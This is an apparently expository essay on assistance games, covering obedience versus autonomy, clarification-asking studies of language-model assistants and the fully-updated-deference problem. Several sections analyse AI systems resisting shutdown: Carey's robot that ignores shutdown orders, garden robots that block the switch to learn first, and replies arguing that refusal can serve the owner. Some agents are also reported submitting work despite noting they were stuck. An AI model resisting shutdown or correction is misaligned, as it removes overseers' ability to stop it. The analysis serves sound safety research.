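If θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, a₃ is best, and if it is negative, a₁ is best. If it is zero, all three tie. No θ makes a₂ better than both others, so an order to take a₂ is dominated, and the robot always treats it as an error. Suppose the three actions are low, middle and high heating, and the features are warmth and electricity use, which rise together. An owner who orders the middle setting may be thinking of a baby who should be neither too hot nor too cold, but the robot has no feature for that. If a₂ were "switch yourself off", the robot would never obey that order either.

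### Too few features and too many

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose from 10 actions at each step and a human who cared about 10 features, with β = 2. They drew θ and each action's features from standard normal distributions. As the theorems predict, an MLE robot's advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders.

Milli and colleagues also varied the noise in the human's orders, comparing β = 1, 2, 5 and 10. They found that a noisier human eventually gains more from an autonomous robot, because the robot has more errors to correct. But the gain comes more slowly, since each order carries less information, so for a while the robot's advantage can be smaller with a noisy human than with a more careful one.

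The robot in these runs knew which features mattered. Other runs varied the number of features in the robot's model from 1 to 20, while the human still cared about 10. A robot with missing features was less obedient than one with the right model, and its advantage could fall below zero, meaning the human would have done better with a blindly obedient robot. A robot with surplus features was more obedient than one with the right model. It still reached the maximum advantage eventually, because its hypotheses included the true reward, with zero weight on the features that didn't matter.

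Missing features cause disobedience because they limit which orders the robot can explain. In the extreme case of a robot with one feature, the reward it learns can only favor having as much of that feature as possible or as little as possible. Of 10 actions, it can explain an order for the one with the most of the feature or the one with the least, and it treats orders for the other eight as errors. With more features, it can find a reward that explains more of the orders, including several at once, so it is slower to decide that the human has made a mistake.

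Missing features can also do harm when every order makes sense. Suppose the owner of the heating robot sleeps better in a warm room in winter and a cool one in summer, but the robot's model has no feature for the season. After 120 winter nights, "warm" leads "cool" by about 55 orders. In summer the lead shrinks by about 0.46 a night, so the robot takes roughly another 120 nights to switch to cooling. Until then, it heats the room every night and follows the owner's order only when the owner mistakenly asks for "warm". A is about −1.46 a night. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret".

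They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This is sensible because extra features slow the robot's learning, while a missing feature can make it worse than useless. But the advice doesn't help with features that nobody thought to include.

### The trial period and Carey's objection

A robot might also detect that its model is too small. Milli and colleagues have it follow every order during a trial period, which lasts 10 orders in their simulations. For each order, the robot computes the maximum-likelihood θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. A robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have, provided dominated orders are rare. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and continues to obey every order. Otherwise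 it starts to act on its estimate from all the orders it has heard.

In simulation, this robot earned more than the plain MLE robot when features were missing and about as much when no features were missing. The test depends on the guarantee about first orders, and Milli and colleagues know of no comparably simple test for the posterior-mean robot.

The test is weaker than these results may suggest, because it checks only whether some reward could explain each order by itself. With 10 actions whose features vary at random, nine features are enough to make every action the best one for some θ, so a robot that is missing one feature out of ten will always pass. This does little harm here, since in the long run such a robot earns about 95% of the best possible reward, well above what the noisy human achieves. But the heating robot also passes, because "warm" and "cool" each make sense on their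 own. A ten-night trial in January contains no sign of what will happen in July.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the test relies on the rest of the robot working properly. In Carey's example, the human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, and always orders the better one. Because of a programming error, the robot represents both as the same action, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial it predicts every order, so it passes. Afterwards it performs the worse action forever, and by its own records it has never disobeyed. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down.

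This objection applies to any check that a robot runs on its own perceptions. The trial period is still useful because it catches some robots with missing features, a more ordinary failure than confusing two actions. But passing the trial is poor grounds for letting a robot overrule a shutdown order. Carey also constructs shutdown games in which the robot disregards the human's orders because the designer gave it the wrong reward function.

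### What the tradeoff establishes

In the tradeoff Milli and colleagues describe between obedience and autonomy advantage, a positive advantage requires some disobedience, but disobedience does not guarantee an advantage. The result that A is never negative holds on average over the robot's own posterior, and as Carey points out, it fails if that posterior is wrong. An owner whose robot overrides a quarter of all orders can't tell from that rate alone whether the robot is correcting mistakes or making them, because that depends on whether its model is right.

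The simplified model also leaves out some of the harm that a bad override can do. Since the robot's action has no effect on the next state, a mistaken override spoils only one step. In a world with irreversible actions, the early overrides in the heating example, up to 27% of which are mistakes, would matter much more. The human in the model can also respond to disobedience only by giving the next order. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers make sure they err towards obedience.

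### Tests with people and with language models

The closest tests with people come from shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own steering towards the goal it infers the person has. The robot can then be more or less obedient, depending on how much control the person keeps.

In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) had 12 people move a cursor past obstacles to targets. Their system used Bayes' rule and a noisily rational model of the user to infer which target the user wanted. Its share of control rose from about 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as its estimate of the target became more certain. People reached the target 98.3% of the time with help, against 72.1% without it, and took less than half as long. The autonomy advantage was positive, but the conditions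 were favourable because the system had a list of the possible targets.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested a robot with a complete and an incomplete list of the objects its user might want. Eighteen people used a joystick to control a real robot arm. When the list was complete, the robot's help greatly reduced the joystick effort needed to pick up and place two objects. In another task, the list left out the object people wanted and included only the two in front of it. The robot kept pulling towards those two. People took longer and worked harder than they did without help, and they rated their trust in the robot at 2.1 out of 7, against 4.3 for plain joystick control. None preferred the assisted version. They could finish the task only because the robot's share of control never exceeded 0.8.

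Belsare and colleagues designed that task to be hard for the assisted robot, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. It does reproduce with people what happened in the simulations when features were missing. A version of the robot that used a camera to update its list of objects avoided the problem, and most participants preferred it.

A robot can also keep checking its list of possible goals while it works, which the trial period doesn't allow. In the system from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps proposing new goals that the user might have. If the user steers against the motion for every goal on the list, the robot stops assisting and returns full control. Of 12 users, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives, one of which "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", according to one user. But the system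 differed from the alternatives in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the preference was due to handing back control.

People don't want blind obedience either, at least when an order is plainly dangerous. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to rate robots in short written scenarios, such as one where a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Robots that complied scored 2.84 out of 7 for trust, while those that refused and gave a reason or offered an alternative scored above 6. Refusing was always right in the study because every order was clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people would feel about a robot that refused a sensible order.

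The closest test for language models measures obedience without any learning. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) offered 12 models a choice between taking a marshmallow and waiting, and had the user order whichever option yielded less. In one version, the user ordered the model to take one marshmallow now rather than wait for two. In the other, the user ordered it to wait although taking would yield more.

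Seven models mostly followed both orders, much like the blindly obedient robot. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini almost always chose the higher payoff, like a robot that is certain of the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every order to take the smaller payoff and followed every order to wait. A single obedience rate would put these two halfway between the others and hide that they could always be stopped.

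The experiment can't show whether obedience falls as a model learns, because the models knew the payoffs from the start and had nothing to learn about what the user wanted. It does show that obedience can vary widely for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the order to wait in 1 of 20 trials, and its successor, Opus 4.7, followed it in all 20. Bühler and colleagues think this suggests that developers' design choices largely determine how a model responds to such orders.

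## How often language-model assistants ask, and whether it tracks their uncertainty

Asking before acting is the simplest cautious behaviour, and language-model assistants can do it in plain words. Researchers who count assistants' questions mostly find few. An assistant that doesn't ask may be confident about what the user wants, in which case the theory predicts that it won't ask. Or training may have given it a habit of answering without asking, however unsure it is.

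To test whether asking tracks uncertainty, researchers need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on whether the assistant asks. An ordinary language model has no explicit reward posterior, so they use stand-ins, such as the probabilities a model states on request or how often it repeats the same answer. They can use the theory to work out whether a question would be worth asking given those stand-in beliefs, but not whether the beliefs drive what the model does. The experiments also cover single tasks or short conversations, so they can show whether asking tracks uncertainty at a given moment, but not whether the asking fades over months with the same person.

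### Asking which piece to place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a two-player puzzle. A human Helper sees a target pattern, and an AI Worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker either places one or holds back, usually to ask a question.

The researchers replayed recorded instructions to three models. In a separate call that played no part in choosing the action, they gave each model the same context and asked it to state a probability for every piece. They summarised these probabilities by their entropy, which is zero when one piece has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. An even split between three pieces has an entropy of 1.1 nats, the unit used here.

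| Model | Turns with a question (images / text) | Average entropy when it placed a piece | Average entropy when it held back | Placements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% / 1.6% | 1.58 | 1.87 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% / 23.8% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% / 8.8% | 0.72 | 1.16 | 33% |

The last three columns are for the version in which the models saw the pieces as images. "Text" means they read a written description instead.

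All three models held back more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, though the correlation was modest, between 0.18 and 0.39. The models also differed in how much uncertainty it took to make them hold back. The entropy of GPT-4.1's stated beliefs averaged 1.58 when it went ahead, about the same as an even split between five pieces, while GPT-5's averaged 0.99 when it held back. If the stated beliefs are comparable across models, GPT-4.1 was often uncertain when it went ahead without asking.

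Another proxy for the model's uncertainty suggests the opposite. For 554 placements by GPT-4.1, the researchers also measured the probability the model gave to the piece number as it wrote out its move. This averaged 97%, while its stated probability for the same pieces averaged 55%. The model was right 53% of the time. The 97% figure suggests that GPT-4.1 didn't ask because it was confident, while the 55% figure suggests that it stayed silent out of habit. The stated probabilities match its accuracy much better, which favours habit, but the model gave them in a separate call and may not have used them when it moved.

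Neither measure helps much when the model is sure of the wrong piece. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, entropy rose and the models held back more. When they instead added look-alike pieces to the board, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, but entropy hardly rose and the models mostly held back no more often. Often the model's top choice had moved from the right piece to a look-alike, with almost as much probability as before. On turns where a model did place a piece, entropy identified mistakes only slightly better than chance.

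When the Worker doesn't express doubt, the Helper is also less able to catch its mistakes. The researchers showed recorded turns to 210 people, who judged them as the Helper. Those who saw only the Worker's usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of correct ones. When the message described the chosen piece and expressed doubt on about half of the wrong turns, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. But the researchers had used the right answers to decide where to put the doubt. When they used the model's own entropy instead, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of correct ones.

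### Telling a model to ask

Explicitly telling a model to ask when unsure should weaken its habit of answering. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models this instruction in a simpler game, where a speaker describes one of three colour grids and the model has to pick it out. In a separate run without the instruction, they sampled each model five times per item and used the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence.

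GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items, and it asked more often on harder ones (6% of the easiest items and 17% of the others). Without the option to ask, it had answered 91% of all items correctly, but only 71% of the items where it later asked. Qwen2.5-VL-72B would look more cautious from the number of questions alone, since it asked on 24% of items, but it asked just as often on easy items as on hard ones. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and its accuracy on the items where it asked fell from 78% to 74% after a person answered its questions.

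The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, though it was right only about half the time. Its five samples agreed 88% of the time, so by this measure it was overconfident. Repeated sampling can therefore detect confidence, but not whether the confidence is justified. A model that always falls back on the same guess will also give matching samples, even if it isn't confident.

### Noticing a gap without asking about it

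A more direct test for habit is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous, then see whether it asks for clarification when given the same request. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did this with ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most recognised 60–80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when just given the questions, they nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Su and Cardie blame training that rewards highly rated answers, but they didn't test this. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than it looks, because many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too.

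*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners rarely asked about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on an assumption about what was meant, while language models sometimes did ask. An assistant's low question rate is a fault only if the answers would have been worth having.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. An agent could hardly ever succeed by guessing. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 86% of the time with full information and 17% when it had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 91% to 39%. GPT-5.4 asked for 23% of the missing pieces, and Claude asked for 61%.

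The success rates don't show why an agent failed to ask, so the researchers had a language model classify the records of failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and showed little sign of noticing that they were missing information, which looks like unjustified confidence. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, which looks more like habit. A rule to ask when unsure could therefore help an agent that notices it is stuck, but not one that doesn't.

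Training can make models better at noticing gaps and asking about them. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. The benchmark now includes newer models, and Scale Labs ranks Muse Wonder 1.0 first with a score of 79.7, ahead of MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. A single score per model can't show whether a model proceeds without asking because it is confident or out of habit.

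An October 2026 test comes closer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put obstacles in the way of coding agents that only outside help could remove, and marked the step at which each agent had gathered enough evidence to know this. Across eight frontier models, nearly every run that needed help reached that step, yet about a third carried on until their budget ran out. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help cut this share from 34.0% to 6.7%. An agent that was sure it could finish alone would have had little use for such a tool, so much of the persistence was probably habit. (The tool may also have served as a hint that help was needed.)

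### Putting a price on questions

In theory, an assistant should ask only if the answer is worth more than the question costs. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tested this by stating the cost in the prompt. Their assistant's reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer).

The assistant can answer, ask one question, or give several answers for different readings of the request. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, so at α = 2 a question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than two points.

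The researchers generated many conversations between a small model, Gemma 2 9B, and a simulated user, with different values of α and β. For each request and pair of values, they found which sequence of actions earned the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant, so that a lucky guess didn't count as a good decision. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

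| Assistant | Asked at α = 0 | At α = 2 | At α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

These rates are for general-knowledge questions, two-thirds of them ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for clarification more often as the penalty for asking rose, so it was not weighing the value of an answer against the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash at least asked less often as the penalty rose. The trained assistant also responded sensibly to penalties it had never seen, and asked more often about ambiguous questions (40%) than clear ones (26%).

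Changing the penalty tests whether an assistant takes it into account or just answers out of habit. It doesn't test whether the assistant's confidence is justified, and an assistant can ask at a sensible overall rate while choosing poorly in individual cases. On the same questions, Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked. The trained assistant made the right change in 45% of them.

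### REVOIR: asking when the answer is worth it

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build the value-of-information calculation into the assistant instead of training the assistant to do it. Their method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the unknown θ is what the user means, written out in words. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had earlier used a similar rule for tasks such as medical diagnosis and flight booking, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the assistant afterwards.

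In the question-answering version, REVOIR goes through these steps before each reply:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each meaning. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading it, is the value of answering now.
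3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each possible meaning, updates the weights, and drafts and scores a new answer. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
4. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, REVOIR asks it.

One test question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. Suppose the weights on the two films are 60% and 40%, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1. Answering "Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.6 and asking first has 0.9, so REVOIR asks.

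Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, which also subtracts 0.1. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, answering first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking because the user has to say more only 40% of the time. This depends on the user noticing the mistake and the assistant being able to undo it. People in the puzzle study who couldn't see the board missed most of the mistakes. REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction as one minus its largest weight, so the estimate is close to zero when the assistant is confidently wrong.

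REVOIR uses its own model of the user to simulate replies. In the question-answering tests, the assistant talked to a different simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the true meaning. REVOIR's internal model usually ran on another language model, had different instructions for answering questions, and was given only the five guesses. Both had the same instructions for writing corrections, so the two differed less on that task.

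The researchers widened the difference between the simulated user and REVOIR's internal user by making the simulated user brush off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when it had only one chance to answer, although its internal user never brushed off questions. A reply that pointed to the wrong meaning, the problem Neth raises for the off-switch game, would be harder to cope with than a brush-off, which mostly just wastes a question. No real users talked to the assistant in these tests, but nine people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer was satisfactory. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases.

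REVOIR's clearest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook while respecting preferences it didn't know, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In question answering with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the gains in accuracy were slight. With its highest word limits, REVOIR scored 0.553 out of 1 after 5.6 questions, compared with 0.495 for answering immediately. When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions, received 1.3 corrections, and scored 0.562.

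The researchers also tried a version that asks whichever question reduces its uncertainty most. With the same limits, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. Some uncertainty makes no difference to the answer, so a good assistant's questions should not track entropy too closely, and the correlation with entropy in the puzzle study is only a rough test of whether a model asks well.

REVOIR comes closest to the assistance games of the theory, but its weights on possible meanings are only a rough substitute for a posterior. In the question-answering tests, a language model scores five guesses at the user's meaning afresh each turn instead of applying Bayes' rule, and the true meaning may not be among them. The guarantee that free information never hurts on average therefore doesn't strictly apply. Another language model call estimates how good each answer is, and these estimates can be wrong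 on unfamiliar inputs. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that help only in combination.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary assistants that reason in words before deciding whether to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions as its reasoning effort rose, and very few at any setting above "low". Its accuracy did not rise consistently. More reasoning might have made it more confident, but reasoning can't reveal which film the user meant. A model that asks few questions isn't always guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered by listing every version of the film with its actor, and with more than minimal reasoning these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask.

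## Agents that expect to learn the reward later

In the off-switch game and in the model where a robot learns from orders, the agent loses its reason to defer as it learns. An agent that plans ahead can lose that reason sooner, because if it expects to understand the reward well enough next month, it has a reason today to make sure nobody switches it off before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent is "fully updated" when it has learned everything about the reward that it can, or that it thinks worth learning.

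### Three gardens

In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose reward depends on a fact it doesn't know. Eating cake is worth 8 to this agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, so it has a reason to look into political history. For an assistant, the unknown fact is what its user wants, which the user knows better than the assistant does. That seems to give the assistant a reason to accept shutdown, because people who know the goal may achieve more without it than it would achieve by guessing.

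Yudkowsky's example has three candidate reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with a probability of 1/3. He assumes that no single outcome scores close to the maximum on all three, because the agent would just choose that outcome if it existed. The agent believes that people act on whichever candidate is correct.

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but suppose a robot is laying out a garden for an owner who is equally likely to want vegetables, a meadow or a lawn. The right garden is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0, so a guess is worth about 3.3 on average. The owner knows which garden they want but is slower and clumsier than the robot, and would make a garden worth 6 working alone. The robot should therefore let the owner switch it off and take over. The case for this is stronger when there are more possible gardens. If 100 were equally likely, a guess would be worth 0.1 on average, and even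 a very poor gardener who knew what they wanted would do better.

Now suppose the robot has started on the vegetables when it sees the owner running for the switch. It rules out vegetables, which leaves the meadow and the lawn at 50% each. Let c be everything the owner loses if the robot first finds out which one they want, including their time, the delay and any harm from keeping them away from the switch.

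| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Carry on with vegetables | 0 |
| Switch to a meadow, or to a lawn | 5 |
| Plant half of each | 5 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the garden to the owner | 6 |
| Prevent shutdown, find out which is right, then plant it | 10 − c |

Without the last option, the robot accepts shutdown. Adding that option makes it resist whenever c is less than 4, because it expects to learn more later. Its current beliefs about the garden are the same in both cases.

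In the earlier examples, asking and accepting shutdown went together, because both let the owner decide. Here the robot has a reason to ask which garden the owner wants, but also a reason to block the switch until it has finished planting. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, they answer "red", and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The owner can pass on their advantage over the robot, which is knowledge, by answering a question, but the robot's advantage is skill, which is harder for the owner to pick up.

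### How little learning it takes

An agent can plan on learning the reward without knowing what it will learn. If it is consistent, the average of its possible future beliefs must equal its present ones, so it can't predict which way they will move. The garden robot meets this condition because it still gives the meadow 50%. But it can predict that it will have an answer, and learning first is worth 10 − c whatever the answer is.

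The learning doesn't have to be complete, either. If the robot expects to identify the right garden with probability q, learning first is worth 10q − c. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the off-switch paper, points out that people need time and mental effort to work out what they want, so even an ideal assistant would stop short of identifying the reward fully. This limit doesn't restore deference. Suppose reaching certainty would reduce the payoff by 5, leaving 5, which is less than the owner can manage alone. If reaching 90% reduces it by only 1, learning first is still worth 8, and the robot resists.

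The learning doesn't have to come soon, either. If each year's delay makes the garden worth 5% less and learning has no other downside, the robot will resist shutdown today even if the answer is almost ten years away. A more skilled robot that could make a garden worth 100 would resist shutdown even if learning reduced that value by any amount below 94. It wouldn't even need to learn, because with two candidates left a guess is worth 50.

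A designer might try to stop the robot from learning first by making its uncertainty impossible to resolve through observation. But a robot that can learn nothing from people's behaviour also has no reason to think they are acting on the right reward.

### Other ways to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a version of this problem themselves. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about the reward. They warn in their conclusion that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a separate condition, so that deference depends on both where an agent can get its information and whether its uncertainty is accurate.

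The box of old papers shows when the robot would do this. At the start, with a 20% chance of keepsakes and a noisily rational owner with β = 2, waiting for the owner's decision is worth about 1.11. If the robot could instead open the box, read enough to be sure what the papers are, and then act with the switch disabled, it would get 1.6 minus whatever the owner loses from the switch being disabled. So it would disable the switch if that loss were below about 0.49.

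That 0.49 is the harm the robot expects from the owner's mistakes. If the owner never erred, the robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the robot be better than the owner at achieving what the owner wants, even if the owner makes no mistakes about what that is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a reason to keep the off switch even when the robot knows the reward exactly. The human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and so may see that the robot's plan will end in disaster. A robot could ask about facts as well as preferences before acting, but only if it realised there was something to ask about.

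### A game that lasts a hundred rounds

Freedman and Gleave find the same incentive in a longer version of the off-switch game, and their robot doesn't have to be more skilled than the human to have it. In each of 100 rounds, the robot can take an action, propose one and hear the human's answer, do nothing, or switch itself off, which ends the game. The human can tell it to switch off but can't force it to. The two possible actions are *a*, worth −1 each time, and *b*, worth +1.

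Suppose the robot proposes *a* in the first round and the human tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, the robot would obey, since 0 is better than −1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing now and propose *b* in the next round. If the human agrees, the robot can earn 99 by the end of the game. Even if the robot sees only one chance in a thousand that *b* is worth +1, staying on to ask has an expected value of about 0.1, while obeying is worth 0. Freedman and Gleave conclude that the robot won't switch off as long as it has other actions left to propose.

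The robot isn't exactly defying the human here, because the human could only allow *a* or order a shutdown. Someone who wanted *b* still had to say "off" to prevent *a*. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which means that the robot should drop this action but stay on. A rational human now says "off" only when no action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to stay on after hearing it.

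This repair relies on the human not making mistakes. Suppose the robot initially thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the human gives the wrong signal 10% of the time. After an "off", the robot puts the chance that *b* is good at 10%. It could then ask about *b* in each of the next three rounds without acting, and take *b* in the remaining 96 rounds only if the human approved every time. This plan has an expected value of about 6.9, so the robot stays on even though it is 90% sure that the human was right to order the shutdown.

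Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge longer plans. Asking about one small step at a time would make each answer more reliable but require many more answers. A household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion would be nearly useless.

They take some comfort that their robots, when they fail, usually pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the human has just rejected. A robot that sits idle after a shutdown order is less worrying than one that keeps planting vegetables. But the robot in the 100-round game pauses only so that it can act later, and the human still can't make it stop.

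### When refusing serves the user

Some people who reply to Yudkowsky accept the whole calculation but question whether the result is bad. If learning first reduces the value by 1, the owner of the garden gets 9 instead of 6 because the robot refused to shut down. As long as the robot's prior gives some probability to the true reward and the robot interprets people correctly, refusing is good for the owner by the owner's own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, refusing is harmful only because the true reward isn't among the three candidates. They agree that deference will end but don't think that is a problem in itself, and they blame the harm on the wrong prior.

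Hadfield-Menell said something similar to Filan. If designers have set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is truly gone, "you do actually not need an off switch". (He makes an exception for preferences that drift.)

The reply is right about where the harm comes from, but how reassuring it is depends on how sure designers can be about the prior. Let r be the designer's probability that the robot's candidates include what the owner wants. Suppose that if they don't, the robot makes a garden worth 0. Refusing shutdown is then worth 9r on average, and the designer should want the robot to refuse only if r is above 2/3. If the wrong garden does real damage and is worth −100 instead, r has to be above about 97%.

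The designer also has to consider when owners try to shut the robot down. Suppose r starts at 99%, and owners try in 5% of cases where the robot's candidates include the right garden and in 90% of cases where they don't. Once an owner tries, r falls to about 85%, and a designer who was 99% sure of the prior would now want the switch to work. The robot can't make this calculation because it gives no probability to anything outside its list.

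A designer could avoid that blind spot by giving every possible reward some probability, for instance by spreading the prior over all computer programs, but nobody knows how to build a practical agent that reasons with such a prior. Developers may also have commercial reasons to favour systems that act effectively over systems that keep their beliefs accurate. Some defenders of reward uncertainty therefore think the real obstacles are a wrong prior and the competitive disadvantage of well-calibrated beliefs, and that "fully updated deference" is a misleading name for them. That may be a better explanation, but an agent with a wrong prior or poorly calibrated beliefs will still refuse to shut down.

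Another reply is that people would probably repair the robot and restart it after a shutdown, rather than manage alone. If the owner could expect a garden worth 9.5 from the repaired robot, the present robot would resist only if c were below 0.5. This helps when the robot expects its replacement to serve the same reward. But a robot with a wrong prior expects a corrected replacement to make a garden it considers wrong, so it has a reason to resist having its prior edited.

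### Shutdown requests as evidence

A shutdown request can also change what the agent expects to happen if it stays on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that many agents that care about human preferences would seek shutdown after such a request, because they would expect worse, possibly catastrophic, outcomes if the shutdown failed. This reply rejects the premise that resisting does little harm. In the garden, a robot that saw how frightened the owner was might raise its estimate of c from 1 to 5 and let the owner switch it off.

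Yudkowsky answers that the agent will take the request into account and then consider again whether to learn more before shutting down. It might conclude that it had badly misjudged the owner and should stay on to find out how. To accept shutdown because of that misjudgment, it would have to believe that it would still be wrong after all its further learning, and more wrong than people left to themselves. Agents that find evidence of bias in their reasoning normally correct for it and trust the corrected result.

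Yudkowsky suggests a puzzle from decision theory, Death in Damascus, as a possible model. A man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, has told him that whichever city he picks will be the wrong one. An agent that believed something like this about its own conclusions might choose to shut down. Yudkowsky offers this as a direction for research, and it isn't clear that any decision theory gives the right result.

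Hadfield-Menell questions a more basic premise, that a capable AI will be a fully rational maximiser. He told Filan that it is probably a mistake to build systems that approach full rationality in the limit, and that managing goals may matter as much to intelligence as achieving them. Filan replied that it is hard to avoid building such systems. If Hadfield-Menell is right, designers could build systems to which the argument doesn't apply, but the theorem about deference wouldn't apply to them either, because it assumes the same kind of maximiser.

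### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate of building uncertainty into an AI's objective, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the machine is cautious because more evidence about the true objective may arrive. Yudkowsky argues that the same possibility gives the machine a reason to stay switched on.

The two exchanged written replies, which Astral Codex Ten published. Russell points out that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. If the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be sure people will let it continue, so it should give them the chance to stop it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

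Suppose the garden robot thinks that learning first will probably reduce the reward by 1, but that there is a 10% chance it will reduce it by 20 for some reason only the owner knows. Staying on is then 3 better than shutdown with probability 90% and 16 worse with probability 10%. Staying on without permission adds 1.1 on average. Asking an owner who never errs adds 2.7, because the owner will refuse in the bad case, so the robot asks. But a robot that is sure the reduction is 1 has no such reason to ask. Russell's reply rejects the premise that the AI will be sure staying on is an improvement, so it works only while the AI has doubts about that.

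Yudkowsky responds that an AI will stop exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its uncertainty about the reward, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee this and will defend itself now so that it reaches that point.

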